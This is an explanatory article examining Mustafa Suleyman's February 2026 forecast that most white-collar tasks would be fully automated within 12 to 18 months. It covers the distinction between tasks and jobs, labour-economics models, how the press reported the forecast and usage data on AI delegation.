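# Mustafa Suleyman's forecast that most white-collar tasks will be automated within 18 months

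## The February 2026 interview and what it predicted

On 11 February 2026 the *Financial Times* published an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, forecast that AI would soon take over most white-collar work, meaning professional, managerial and clerical work done mostly at a computer. He expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within "12 to 18 months". The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* printed the passage in full. It comes from a 21-minute video conversation, mostly about other topics, with Roula Khalaf, the editor of the *Financial Times*.

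### Suleyman, Microsoft AI and some terms

Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, now part of Google, with Demis Hassabis, and later co-founded the start-up Inflection AI (Fortune, 2025). He joined Microsoft in 2024 and runs the division that operates Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and trains its own models. In November 2025 he took charge of a new group within that division, the MAI Superintelligence Team, which Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described as a bid to catch up in a crowded and expensive race. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people across a broad range of fields.

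"Humanist" is Suleyman's own qualifier. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he described systems that stay within limits, tend to specialise in one domain and leave people in control, and he rejected an unbounded entity with a high degree of autonomy. This is in slight tension with a forecast of full automation, in which no person does or checks any part of a task. The two are compatible if the machine's autonomy extends only to the task it is doing, though that still gives it considerable autonomy.

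In AI, a model is a computer program that developers train instead of writing it rule by rule. They run huge amounts of text, code or images through the program and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the patterns in that material. A user can then type a request, and the model will produce an answer, code or a picture. A foundation model is general enough for companies to build many different products on it. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so it can lose that status within months without changing.

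An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a goal over many steps. The model chooses an action, such as opening a spreadsheet, and the software around it performs the action and returns the result. This repeats until the model reports that the work is finished. One example is Claude Cowork, which the AI company Anthropic launched in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, described it as a tool that reads, changes and creates files on a user's computer. Agents matter to the forecast because fully automating a task means doing every step of it. A chatbot that only drafts a contract clause leaves a lawyer to find the right document, paste the clause in and send it off.

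### The mood in February 2026

Suleyman spoke at a nervous time. Twelve days earlier, on 30 January, Anthropic had released eleven plugins for Cowork, add-ons that fit the agent to a particular business function. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) listed sales, finance and legal versions among them. According to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, the legal plugin reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements. Another plugin drafted content and planned campaigns for marketing staff, and Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* also listed one for product managers. Together, the plugins came close to covering the four occupations that Suleyman named in the interview.

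Investors reacted by selling shares in the companies whose programs and databases those professions already use. *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) reported that on Tuesday 3 February Thomson Reuters and the online legal service LegalZoom each fell by more than 15%, and RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, fell by a double-digit percentage. Most of the companies recovered part of the loss the next day. On 5 February OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced Frontier, a platform on which companies can build and manage AI agents. It promised "AI coworkers" that would take on many of the tasks people already do on a computer, and named HP, Uber and the insurer State Farm among the first customers (OpenAI, 2026). By 10 February the S&P 500 software and services index had lost about $1 trillion in value since 28 January, according to *Anthropic's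 latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (Cyber Daily, 2026). Traders called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), the business of renting out programs by subscription.

How much of the selloff the agents caused is less clear than the nickname implies. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, attributed it to launches by Anthropic and OpenAI, but the falls of 3 February came two days before OpenAI's announcement, and the trillion-dollar figure is measured from two days before Anthropic's plugins appeared. Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026) described the 3 February drop as part of a slide that had already begun. The analysts Zahn consulted disagreed about what it meant. Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University, thought rudimentary legal services were "low-hanging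 fruit". Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush found the model impressive but did not expect large companies to leave their existing suppliers over it.

The share prices are weak evidence for Suleyman's forecast because they reflect what investors expected software sellers to earn. A legal publisher can lose customers to a cheaper AI tool even if lawyers still do, or at least check, every task they did before.

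Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, posted an essay on X on Tuesday 10 February, and Fortune ran a shorter version the next day, the same day the interview appeared. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) reported that the post had 73 million views by Thursday morning, but cautioned that X's metrics are not always reliable. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic closed offices and schools. He wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical part of his job: he described an application in plain English, left his computer for four hours and came back to finished work. He thought that lawyers, accountants and consultants would be next, and that in the medium term "nothing that can be done on a computer is safe".

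Chilson and Frazier (2026) replied to Shumer nine days later in the same magazine, in *Something big is happening in AI*. They granted that AI can complete complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed but called the essay's tone and its other conclusions irresponsible. Shumer's evidence was narrow. It came mostly from one founder's experience of making software, plus a few conversations with lawyers. But he was more careful than Suleyman about timing. He thought AI might be able to cause massive disruption by the end of 2026, and that the effects would then take some time to spread through the economy. He also expected work to hold out longer where a licensed person has to sign it off and take legal responsibility. Suleyman's forecast, at least as he phrased it, includes no such delay.

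### Two claims in one forecast

In this passage of the interview, Suleyman conflates a claim about ability with a claim about automation. The ability claim is that AI will do most professional tasks as well as people do. Researchers can test that outside the workplace by giving sample tasks to an AI system and to professionals, then having judges compare the results. The automation claim is that machines will actually be doing most of those tasks unaided, and testing it requires observing workplaces.

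Suleyman linked the two claims with the word "so", as though automation followed from ability, but it doesn't have to. A law firm might own a system that drafts contracts as well as its solicitors do, and still have a solicitor read each one because the firm's insurer requires it. An employer can also automate a task before a system matches a professional, if it decides that somewhat worse output is good enough at a fraction of the price. The evidence for each claim therefore has to be considered separately.

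Suleyman's sentence about human-level performance contains no deadline. He applied the 12 to 18 months to full automation, which is much harder to achieve. Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), an unofficial summary of the whole conversation, gives the same period for what Suleyman called professional-grade AGI, a system that can do most of what a regular professional does in a day. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ.) On that reading, he was mainly predicting when AI would be able to do the work, and "will be fully automated" loosely meant "could be". This is perhaps the more charitable interpretation, but the words he used, which the news reported, are about automation.

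Even taken literally, his words leave a lot undecided. "Most" requires a count, and he did not give one. Suppose an accountant reconciles forty small accounts in a week and spends the rest of the week arguing with a tax office over a single return. A machine that does the reconciliations has automated forty of forty-one tasks but perhaps half of the working hours. The four occupations may be the full scope of the claim or only examples, since "professional tasks" could also cover the work of architects and doctors. Many readers thought he was talking about jobs, which he denied in June 2026 (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*).

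"Human-level" is also unclear, since a contract that satisfies a newly qualified lawyer may not satisfy a senior partner. Nor did Suleyman say where the automation would take place. A single demonstration would meet the loosest version of the forecast, and a product that any firm can buy would meet a stricter one. The strictest version would require most firms, in rich and poor countries, to have stopped using people for most of these tasks. Finally, he did not say who would judge the results. The company that sells the system, the employer who pays for it, the client who relies on the work and an outside researcher could judge the same output differently.

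### The rest of the interview

Several other remarks in the conversation bear on the forecast, either as reasons for it or as plans that depend on it.

- Suleyman argued from computing power: by his figures, the computation that goes into training models has grown a trillion-fold in fifteen years and will grow another thousand-fold in the next three.
- He offered software engineering as the field where the change had already come, since many engineers now use AI for the "vast majority of their code production", and he dated the shift to the previous six months, in the words quoted by Landymore, in *Microsoft AI CEO*.
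- He expected models to reach what he calls artificial capable intelligence during 2026, a stage before AGI at which an AI can achieve complex practical goals with little oversight, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million by inventing and selling a product.
- Within two or three years, he thought, teams of coordinated AI systems would be able to run large institutions.
- He wanted "true self-sufficiency" for Microsoft, meaning frontier models of its own, after a restructuring of its contracts with OpenAI the previous October, as OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties* summarised it.
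- Making a new model would become as easy as making a podcast, he said in a passage that TechRadar's *I think we’re going to have a human-level performance* reproduced, so that every institution and person could have an AI designed to suit them.
- He expected professional-grade AGI to win Microsoft a large share of the market for business software, according to TechSpot.

### The forecast window

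Suleyman's forecast window runs from 11 February 2027 to 11 August 2027, 12 to 18 months after the interview appeared. Strictly, "within" makes August the deadline and allows the forecast to come true at any time before it, so a shortfall in February would not refute him.

By early December 2026, just under ten months had passed since the interview, a little more than half of the full 18, and the forecast window had not yet begun. Suleyman was still running Microsoft AI, but his newer forecast allowed more time. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* that on 7 December Suleyman put the arrival of models that exceed human performance on digital knowledge work "likely in '27, but certainly by '28". The newer forecast does not change the February forecast's deadline of August 2027. A verdict may have to wait some time past that date, because workplace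 surveys and official employment figures come out weeks or months after the period they describe.

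## Tasks and jobs

Suleyman's forecast was about tasks, but much of the press reported it as a forecast about jobs. Anyone who checks it in August 2027 will need to distinguish the two. Automating most of a lawyer's tasks could leave the lawyer unemployed or busier than before, and the forecast as he worded it is consistent with either outcome.

### How labour economists use the words

A task is one unit of work within a job, such as reviewing a contract. A job is the set of tasks and responsibilities that an employer pays one person to carry out, and an occupation is a group of similar jobs. Economists also distinguish tasks from skills. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as part of a worker's stock of capabilities. A machine can therefore take over a task without having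 the skill that a person used for it.

This way of looking at work owes much to Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They broke work down into activities such as performing a calculation, communicating a piece of information or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of them a computer could do. Their answer was the "routine" ones, which a machine can accomplish by following explicit programmed rules. The rest were "nonroutine", and ranged from reading the scrawl on a cheque to forming a persuasive argument. They put the relationship into an equation:

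Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R and L_N are human labour in routine and nonroutine tasks, C is computer capital, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the nonroutine tasks. Because C is added to L_R, a computer can replace a person in routine work. But L_N multiplies the whole bracket, so cheap computing makes an hour of nonroutine work more productive. In American data from 1960 to 1998, Autor and colleagues found that computerisation was associated with less routine work and more nonroutine cognitive work, as the equation predicts. Computerisation also raised demand for graduates, and almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name.

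The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built models in which employers assign each task to people or machines, and in which innovation can also create new tasks for people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) draws on that work and treats exposure, adoption, reassignment and employment change as separate stages. AI may be able to do a task (exposure) before any firm uses it (adoption), and a firm may use it for some time before taking the task away from a person (reassignment). Employment may or may not then fall. Taken literally, Suleyman's forecast extends only to reassignment, but many of the headlines presented it as a forecast about employment.

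### How "tasks" became "jobs"

The *Financial Times* kept Suleyman's word "tasks" in its headline, "Microsoft AI chief says 18 months until white-collar tasks automated by AI", which appears in the links for The Verge's *Microsoft AI chief thinks superintelligence is near, but won't take your job* (2026). The news site The Decoder also used "tasks" in its headline, but announced "the end of traditional white-collar work" in the line beneath it.

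Other coverage changed "tasks" to "work". Angelo's headline in Fortune predicted 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI", which also changed "most" to "all", although the article itself referred to most tasks. ARY News' *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026) applied "most, if not all" to automation, whereas Suleyman had applied it only to performance. TechRadar described AI as replacing "most white-collar work" in its headline and "white-collar job roles" in its text.

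Other outlets changed "tasks" to "jobs". TechSpot wrote that AI would replace "most white-collar jobs", in an article that embedded the *Financial Times*'s post about "most of the tasks". The headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft's head of AI says white‑collar jobs could vanish* applied the same time limit to jobs, and Morales, at Tom's Hardware, wrote "every white-collar job". Several of these articles quoted Suleyman's full sentence a few lines later, so a reader who got past the headline could see the mismatch. "Work" is the more defensible paraphrase because he began that sentence with "white-collar work", but nothing in it supports "every job".

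The story spread again in May 2026. On 16 May Fortune republished Angelo's article with a new date, the old headline and a note at the foot that a version had run on 13 February. Fortune had changed a "recent conversation" with the *Financial Times* to one "earlier this year", and had added near the end that the three months since "haven't aged his take well". Because the headline still had the 18-month figure, anyone counting from the new date would get November 2027, three months after the real deadline. The same text appeared in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft AI chief says white-collar work will be automated by 18 months*. Also on 16 May, an AI-generated entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs* (2026), classed the forecast as a hazard to employment.

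Michael Davis, a research fellow in law at the University of Technology Sydney, was sceptical of the forecast but also replaced "tasks" with "jobs". Writing for UTS (2026) on 22 May, he said the prediction was "getting another run" and compared it to a tabloid's giant-shark stories. He correctly calculated that 9 to 15 months remained, but wrote that Suleyman had given us 12 to 18 months before "our jobs are completely absorbed by AI".

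Academic work on AI and employment suffers from the same confusion. Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock estimated in 2023 that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and half or more of the tasks of roughly 19%. They counted a task as directly exposed if a model would at least halve the time a person needs for it. That describes augmentation, where a person still does the task with help. In the economics newsletter *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas writes that people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" tend to picture 80% of it disappearing.

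### The June 2026 exchange

Nilay Patel questioned Suleyman about the forecast on 8 June 2026, on The Verge's interview podcast, Decoder. The transcript appears in *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*. After Suleyman described a health-care partnership with the Mayo Clinic, Patel contrasted it with the "vastly more aggressive approach to all of this" that Suleyman had taken four months earlier.

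Patel read out the February sentence. He took it to mean that everyone in the four professions it named would be out of a job within a year. He asked, "Is that still your timeline?"

Suleyman thought his forecast had been quoted slightly out of context, through "a natural misunderstanding between jobs and tasks". He had said "tasks", and "that does not mean jobs". Labour economics, he said, has a taxonomy of the components of a role, such as sending an email, talking to a colleague or putting together a PowerPoint. These "sub-tasks" would "increasingly become digitized, automated", but the role would not necessarily go away, because automation would get rote, time-consuming work done faster. He added that efficiency tends to have "revenge effects", and that earlier technology had made everyone busier and more stressed. People would probably spend less time on "narrow administrative menial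 tasks" and more on creative work and judgement, and could try out more ideas because each would cost less to carry out. He also offered to discuss where things would stand in five, ten or fifteen years.

Patel declined the offer and objected that the sentence did not distinguish between tasks and sub-tasks. It began with "white-collar work", and its examples were whole professions. He took it to mean that most lawyers' jobs would be fully automated and that the practice of law would look totally different within a year. He asked again whether Suleyman was still on that timeline.

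Suleyman replied that "most of the tasks" meant the work people do to get their overall job done, and that automating it would free them for "the more judgment parts" of their work. He said tasks were the components of jobs and roles, a definition economists had used for decades. "It was maybe too nuanced even for the Financial Times," he said, "but nevertheless, that was the intent." He expected automation to keep spreading through "work, tasks, jobs, roles, activity", whether it took a few years, a decade or twenty years. He thought what would matter was who governed the technology and to whom it was accountable.

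Patel also said that the industry had gone "all in" on replacing jobs and met political resistance, and that its leaders had now all softened their language. Patel asked whether the pushback had changed how Suleyman talked. Suleyman answered that his beliefs had not changed in six months, and pointed to the warnings in a book he had written three years earlier.

### Whether he walked it back

Most of the coverage that followed described a retreat. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, called Suleyman the latest AI leader to "walk back" comments about automating white-collar work. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* reported that he "took back" his statements and compared him to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had also softened his tone. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* (2026) described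 a retreat in its headline, but its text said the February comment was "apparently misconstrued". The same outlet had earlier reported that the jobs could vanish.

On the word itself Suleyman is right. He said "tasks" in February, and economists do use the term as he claims. Nobody can fairly report that he took back a forecast about jobs that he had not made in that sentence. Davis's article for UTS also supports him, because it appeared before the podcast. Davis found that the tasks Suleyman had in mind were "pretty prosaic" ones, such as filling in spreadsheets and looking things up, and that Suleyman expected doctors to stay in work and devote themselves to patient care. (Davis wondered what else a doctor's "most fundamental" task could be.)

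Suleyman didn't really answer Patel's follow-up, which was harder. If machines do most of a lawyer's tasks from start to finish by August 2027, law will look totally different by then, whether or not lawyers keep their jobs. Patel asked about the timeline twice, and Suleyman gave a definition each time. He neither repeated nor withdrew his forecast of 12 to 18 months.

His description of the tasks did change. In February he predicted human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks", and in the same conversation he described a system that could do most of what a regular professional does in a day. In June his examples were emails and slides, and the work to be automated was rote and menial. He also spoke of work being done "faster and more efficiently", which sounds more like augmentation than full automation. It is therefore fair to say that he "walked back" his forecast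 about tasks, but not about jobs. He restated the forecast in much milder terms while maintaining that his view was the same. The Verge's title for the episode, which said superintelligence "won't take your job", overstated his reassurance. He said only that the role would not necessarily go, and a few minutes later he included jobs and roles among the things to be automated.

### What half a lawyer's hours would do to employment

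If Suleyman's forecast comes true for lawyers, whether they have less work will depend mainly on how much more legal work clients buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, written ε. If ε is 0.5, a 1% price cut raises the quantity clients buy by about 0.5%. The aleximas essay gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten, and customers still want only ten in total, the firm will fire nine people, but it may hire if customers buy far more calculators because they are cheaper.

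For the lawyers, let AI take over a share s of the hours that go into each piece of legal work, at no cost.

1. Each piece of work now needs only (1−s) of the hours it needed before.
2. The price falls in the same proportion, to (1−s) of what it was.
3. Clients respond by buying (1−s)^(−ε) times as much work.
4. Total hours, and with them employment, change by the product of the two factors: (1−s) × (1−s)^(−ε) = (1−s)^(1−ε).

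If AI halves the hours of work needed for each unit of output, employment falls by 29% when the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5, stays level when it is 1, and rises by 41% when it is 1.5.

| Share of hours AI takes over (s) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −13% | 0 | +15% |
| 50% | −29% | 0 | +41% |
| 90% | −68% | 0 | +216% |

The same amount of automation can shrink a profession or enlarge it, so a forecast about tasks is not enough to predict job losses. These values of ε are only illustrations, and the formula rests on several assumptions. It leaves out the cost of AI, which makes little difference if the software is cheap compared with an hour of a lawyer's time. It also holds lawyers' pay and working week constant and leaves out time spent checking the AI's work. If a lawyer spends an hour checking for every four hours saved, the true value of s is lower.

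The assumption about prices is more doubtful. A legal fee also covers rent, insurance and support staff, and a firm facing little competition may keep part of the saving. Say lawyers' time makes up 60% of the fee and AI halves that time. The price then falls by 30% instead of 50%, and employment drops by 29% even when ε is 1. For employment to stay the same, ε would have to be about 1.9.

Such a large fall in price would probably also change ε. With ε at 1.5, the formula makes employment grow without limit as s approaches 100%, which is impossible because people have only so many wills to write and disputes to settle. Perhaps the weakest assumption is that clients will keep buying from lawyers at all. A company that can get a contract reviewed by AI for next to nothing may stop sending contracts to its law firm, and lower prices for the firm's remaining work will not necessarily bring the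 company back. All of these problems except the cost of checking make the outcome worse for lawyers than the table suggests.

### Why the remaining tasks matter

The formula counts hours and weights them all equally. In most professional work, tasks depend on one another, and the change in a worker's value depends on which tasks remain. Autor argued in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, that most work draws on many different inputs, so raising productivity in some tasks almost necessarily increases "the economic value of the remaining tasks".

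His illustration was a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of the steps in a production process instead of adding it up. If a job has ten steps and a worker gets each right 95% of the time, the whole job comes out right about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%. A step that always fails ruins the whole job, and improving any step increases the benefit of improving the others.

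*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to machines that take over part of a job. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. Output is the product of all the qualities, (a×h/n)^n. When the firm automates k tasks, the machine does each of them at a fixed quality θ and the worker divides the same hours equally among the rest, so output becomes θ^k × (a×h/(n−k))^(n−k).

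Suppose a lawyer splits a 40-hour week equally among four tasks, each done at a quality of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities. If a machine of quality θ takes over two of the tasks, the lawyer can spend 20 hours on each of the others, which doubles their quality and makes output 4θ². A machine that is 80% as good as the lawyer therefore raises output from 1 to 2.56. This gain from doing fewer tasks is the "focus" effect. The quality the machine needs to break even rises with the number of tasks it takes over, from about 42% for one task to 50% for two and about 63% for three. It is 100% for all four, because the lawyer then has no remaining tasks to spend more time on.

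The example overstates the focus effect, because doubling the time spent on a client meeting seldom makes it twice as good. Even so, Gans and Goldfarb show that pay can rise under partial automation when the person still does the part that limits the quality of the whole. They conclude that indices which add up exposed tasks overstate job losses where tasks depend on one another in this way. This is a reason not to read "most of those tasks" as "most of those jobs". Two other papers suggest that even the share of tasks is a poor guide. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) argues that which tasks a firm automates matters as much as how many. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the order of the steps matters too, because automating a step saves more when AI can also do the steps next to it. If AI can do every step of a five-step process except the last, the work passes to a person once, but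 if the exception is the middle step, the work has to go to a person and back again, which loses some of the saving.

The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) suggested that forecasts like Suleyman's take too little account of "what other people's jobs entail", and that faster work could increase output and, with it, the need for co-ordination and decision-making.

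If Suleyman is right about AI's future judgement, the protection that the O-ring argument describes for professionals is temporary. In 2003 people still did the tasks that nobody could reduce to rules, and Autor and colleagues wrote that these did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computerisation. Suleyman expects AI to take over professional tasks of exactly that kind. In June he left judgement to people, but on 7 December, in the interview that Lichtenberg reported, he expected AI systems to become "incredible planners, decision makers with great judgment and taste". The message to white-collar workers would then be, as a reader commenting on the aleximas essay put it, "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". Gans and Goldfarb's model gives some support to the idea of a sudden change, because in it firms may automate several tasks at once even if the machines improve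 smoothly.

### Radiologists and a junior post

Radiologists are a common example of people who keep their jobs while machines learn their tasks. According to the aleximas essay, American regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, and 66% of doctors use at least one AI tool, mainly for dictating notes and supporting diagnosis. The software usually does the routine pattern recognition, while the doctor handles the complex cases, talks to patients and makes the clinical judgement, much as the O-ring model predicts.

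The radiology example is weaker than it looks, because the number of approved tools doesn't measure how many hospitals use them, and the 66% covers doctors in general. More importantly, radiologists still make the diagnoses that these tools support, so reading scans has been augmented but not fully automated. Radiology shows that AI can be good at a central task without ending the job, but Suleyman's forecast is closer to a case where no one checks the AI's readings, and the example leaves open what happens to radiologists then.

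His distinction between tasks and jobs is much less reassuring for someone whose job consists almost entirely of tasks AI can do. A law firm might have twenty junior employees who each spend 38 hours a week sorting documents, checking citations and preparing first drafts, and two hours talking to clients. If AI took over the 38 hours, each junior would still have two hours of work that only a person can do, so AI would not have automated the whole job. But the firm could give the remaining 40 hours of work to one person. It would need twenty times as much client work to keep all twenty employed full-time.

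Employers also have more reason to automate narrow jobs. The aleximas essay gives the example of a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm saves the worker's whole salary if that is the last task in the job, but must keep paying the worker if nineteen other tasks remain. The essay therefore predicts that truck drivers are in more danger than management consultants, although AI can already do more of a consultant's work. In the professions Suleyman named, the same reasoning implies that a junior who reviews documents all week is at more risk than a partner who wins clients, negotiates and signs the advice.

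## What "fully automated" means

Suleyman's forecast has at least three readings, even if full automation means that no person does or checks any part of a task, because he did not say how many employers would have to adopt it. In the loosest reading, AI could do most white-collar tasks unaided if an employer let it. In a stricter reading, some firms would let AI do these tasks unaided in their ordinary business. In the strictest reading, most firms would do so.

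The forecast could come true on the loosest reading and fail on the strictest. Suppose that by August 2027 an AI system can do 70 of an accountant's 100 tasks as well as the accountant does. Suppose also that 200 of a country's 10,000 accounting firms stop checking its work on those tasks, while the other 9,800 still have a person read everything before it goes to a client. AI could then do most of the tasks, but only 2% of firms would let it do them unchecked.

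One or two unusual companies would be enough to meet a standard of "some firms". A standard of "most firms" is much harder to meet, but it still requires less automation than many people would picture. If all firms were the same size, and 60% of them automated 60% of their tasks while the rest automated none, most firms would have automated most of their tasks, but people would still be doing or checking 64% of all the work.

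### Four hard cases

In American federal courts, a lawyer must sign every brief filed for a client, certifying that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. An AI system might be able to write the whole brief, so the task could count as fully automated if the test is what AI could do. But a firm that obeys the rule can't leave the brief entirely to AI. If the brief is divided into several tasks, finding precedents and drafting the argument could still count as fully automated, because neither needs its own signature. That is a little generous, since the lawyer's review is a check on the drafting. Still, the verdict on the forecast will depend in good part on how the tasks are divided.

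An audit opinion is more restricted, because the law limits who can give one. In the United States, only an accounting firm registered with the audit regulator can audit a listed company, and in Britain a named, qualified individual has to sign the firm's report. Software can't meet either requirement. But these rules cover only a small part of an auditor's work. Much of the week is spent matching invoices to payments and testing ledger entries, which the partner who signs is responsible for but doesn't have to redo. Suleyman's forecast is about "most" tasks, so it could still come true even if a person has to sign the opinion.

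Marketing has no licensing requirement to prevent full automation. Suppose an agent writes the adverts, picks the audience and sets the budget for a campaign that used to take 40 hours, and a manager spends a minute reviewing and approving it. Strictly, this is augmentation, because a person checked the work, although 99.96% of the labour has gone. The important question is whether the manager ever rejects a campaign. A manager who sends back one in ten is exercising judgement that the agent lacks. If the manager has approved 500 in a row without opening them, nobody is checking the work and the firm could remove the approval step.

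A project plan may depend on persuading colleagues. AI can already produce a schedule, but the schedule is useless if the engineers reject the dates or another department won't lend two people. A machine could do the task alone if it is only to write the plan, but if the task includes getting the plan agreed, an agent would have to bargain with people who may give way only to someone with authority or someone they owe a favour. A firm could order its staff to accept the agent's schedule, so the obstacle depends partly on how the firm is run.

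### Delegation and assistance in usage data

The *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), part of Anthropic's series on how people use its Claude models, sorts conversations into five types. It counts two as automation: "directive" use, where the user hands over a task, and a "feedback loop", where the user reacts and Claude revises. The other three, which it counts as augmentation, are iterating on a task together, having Claude check the user's own work, and learning.

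Claude use is split roughly evenly between augmentation and automation. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) put augmentation at 52% of use on the Claude site, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* put automation at 45%. By February 2026 augmentation had risen to 53%, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*.

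The 45% figure does not mean that AI fully automates 45% of anything. One of Anthropic's examples of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which means the user has read the draft. Someone who types "translate this document" will probably read the translation too. Also, 42% of the February conversations were personal, and the data exclude work that people never bring to Claude.

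Businesses can also connect their own software to Claude through an API, which is closer to full automation because a program sends the requests without anyone typing. In September 2025 Anthropic's *Economic Index* classed 77% of business use through the API as automated. By February 2026 the share had fallen sharply, which PPC Land attributed to a change in how workflows are classified. Over the preceding three months, sales outreach, such as finding leads and drafting cold emails, and financial market monitoring had each at least doubled their share of API traffic. But PYMNTS described business use as concentrated in a limited set of tasks, with few processes automated from end to end.

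The newest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), measured how much Claude decides for itself. When people used chat or Cowork to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programmers, the median session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions use the most capable models more often, but a gap in autonomy remained when the researchers compared sessions on the same model. People apparently delegate more when a product is designed for it. They also stay more involved when the work is valuable. Users took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as in those about tasks from the worst-paid third.

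For the same report, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users from April 2026 onwards. It asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, both then and in 12 months' time, which falls inside Suleyman's forecast window. Just over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of them by then. Even among these frequent users, about 30% of whom had computing and mathematical jobs, nearly two-thirds expected less than Suleyman did. The survey also asked only whether AI could do the tasks, not whether it would be used to do them. People with at least 15 years' experience put the current share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did.

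*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed Microsoft's data on about 5.5 million sessions in which its customers used the chat version of its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its breakdown by occupation used 175,274 prompts from the week of 16 February 2026, just after Suleyman's interview appeared. The occupational groups closest to the four professions he named used Copilot mainly to look things up and to polish text.

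| Share of prompts | Looking up information | Editing text | Writing new text | Summarising | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and compliance | 35% | 32% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Financial services and analysis | 34% | 28% | 9% | 4% | 6% |
| Programme and product management | 30% | 28% | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| Marketing and advertising | 26% | 35% | 15% | 4% | 4% |

Counts and colleagues called this use generally "assistive", and the table supports this. A lawyer who asks Copilot to improve a paragraph, for example, still has to finish the brief. The researchers also estimated that 36.6% of the work in banking and 46.9% in consulting consisted of activities that hardly appeared in the Copilot data, such as negotiating contracts. The sample covers only chat, so it leaves out what Copilot does directly inside a Word or Excel file, where agents now do some of their work. By July 2026 Copilot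 had more than 30 million paid seats, and Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) described AI as moving from "assistant to active participant". The February data may therefore understate how much work users now delegate.

*Working with AI*, an earlier Microsoft study by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), separated what the user wanted to do from what the AI did. In 40% of the conversations, the two had no work activity in common. For example, someone might be trying to fix a printer while the AI was explaining how. The study scored each occupation from 0 to 1 on how far AI successfully helped with or performed its activities. Lawyers and judges scored 0.17, managers in advertising, marketing and sales 0.18, and financial specialists, a group that includes accountants, 0.23. Jobs in media and finance leaned towards delegation. Tomlinson and colleagues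 warned against treating a high score as a prediction of automation, and their 200,000 conversations date from 2024, before office agents were common.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by businesses. Every two weeks it contacts 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million and asks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used to produce goods and services. The Bureau then widened it to any business function, and measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Charts that join the two series therefore show a surge that comes mostly from the change in wording.

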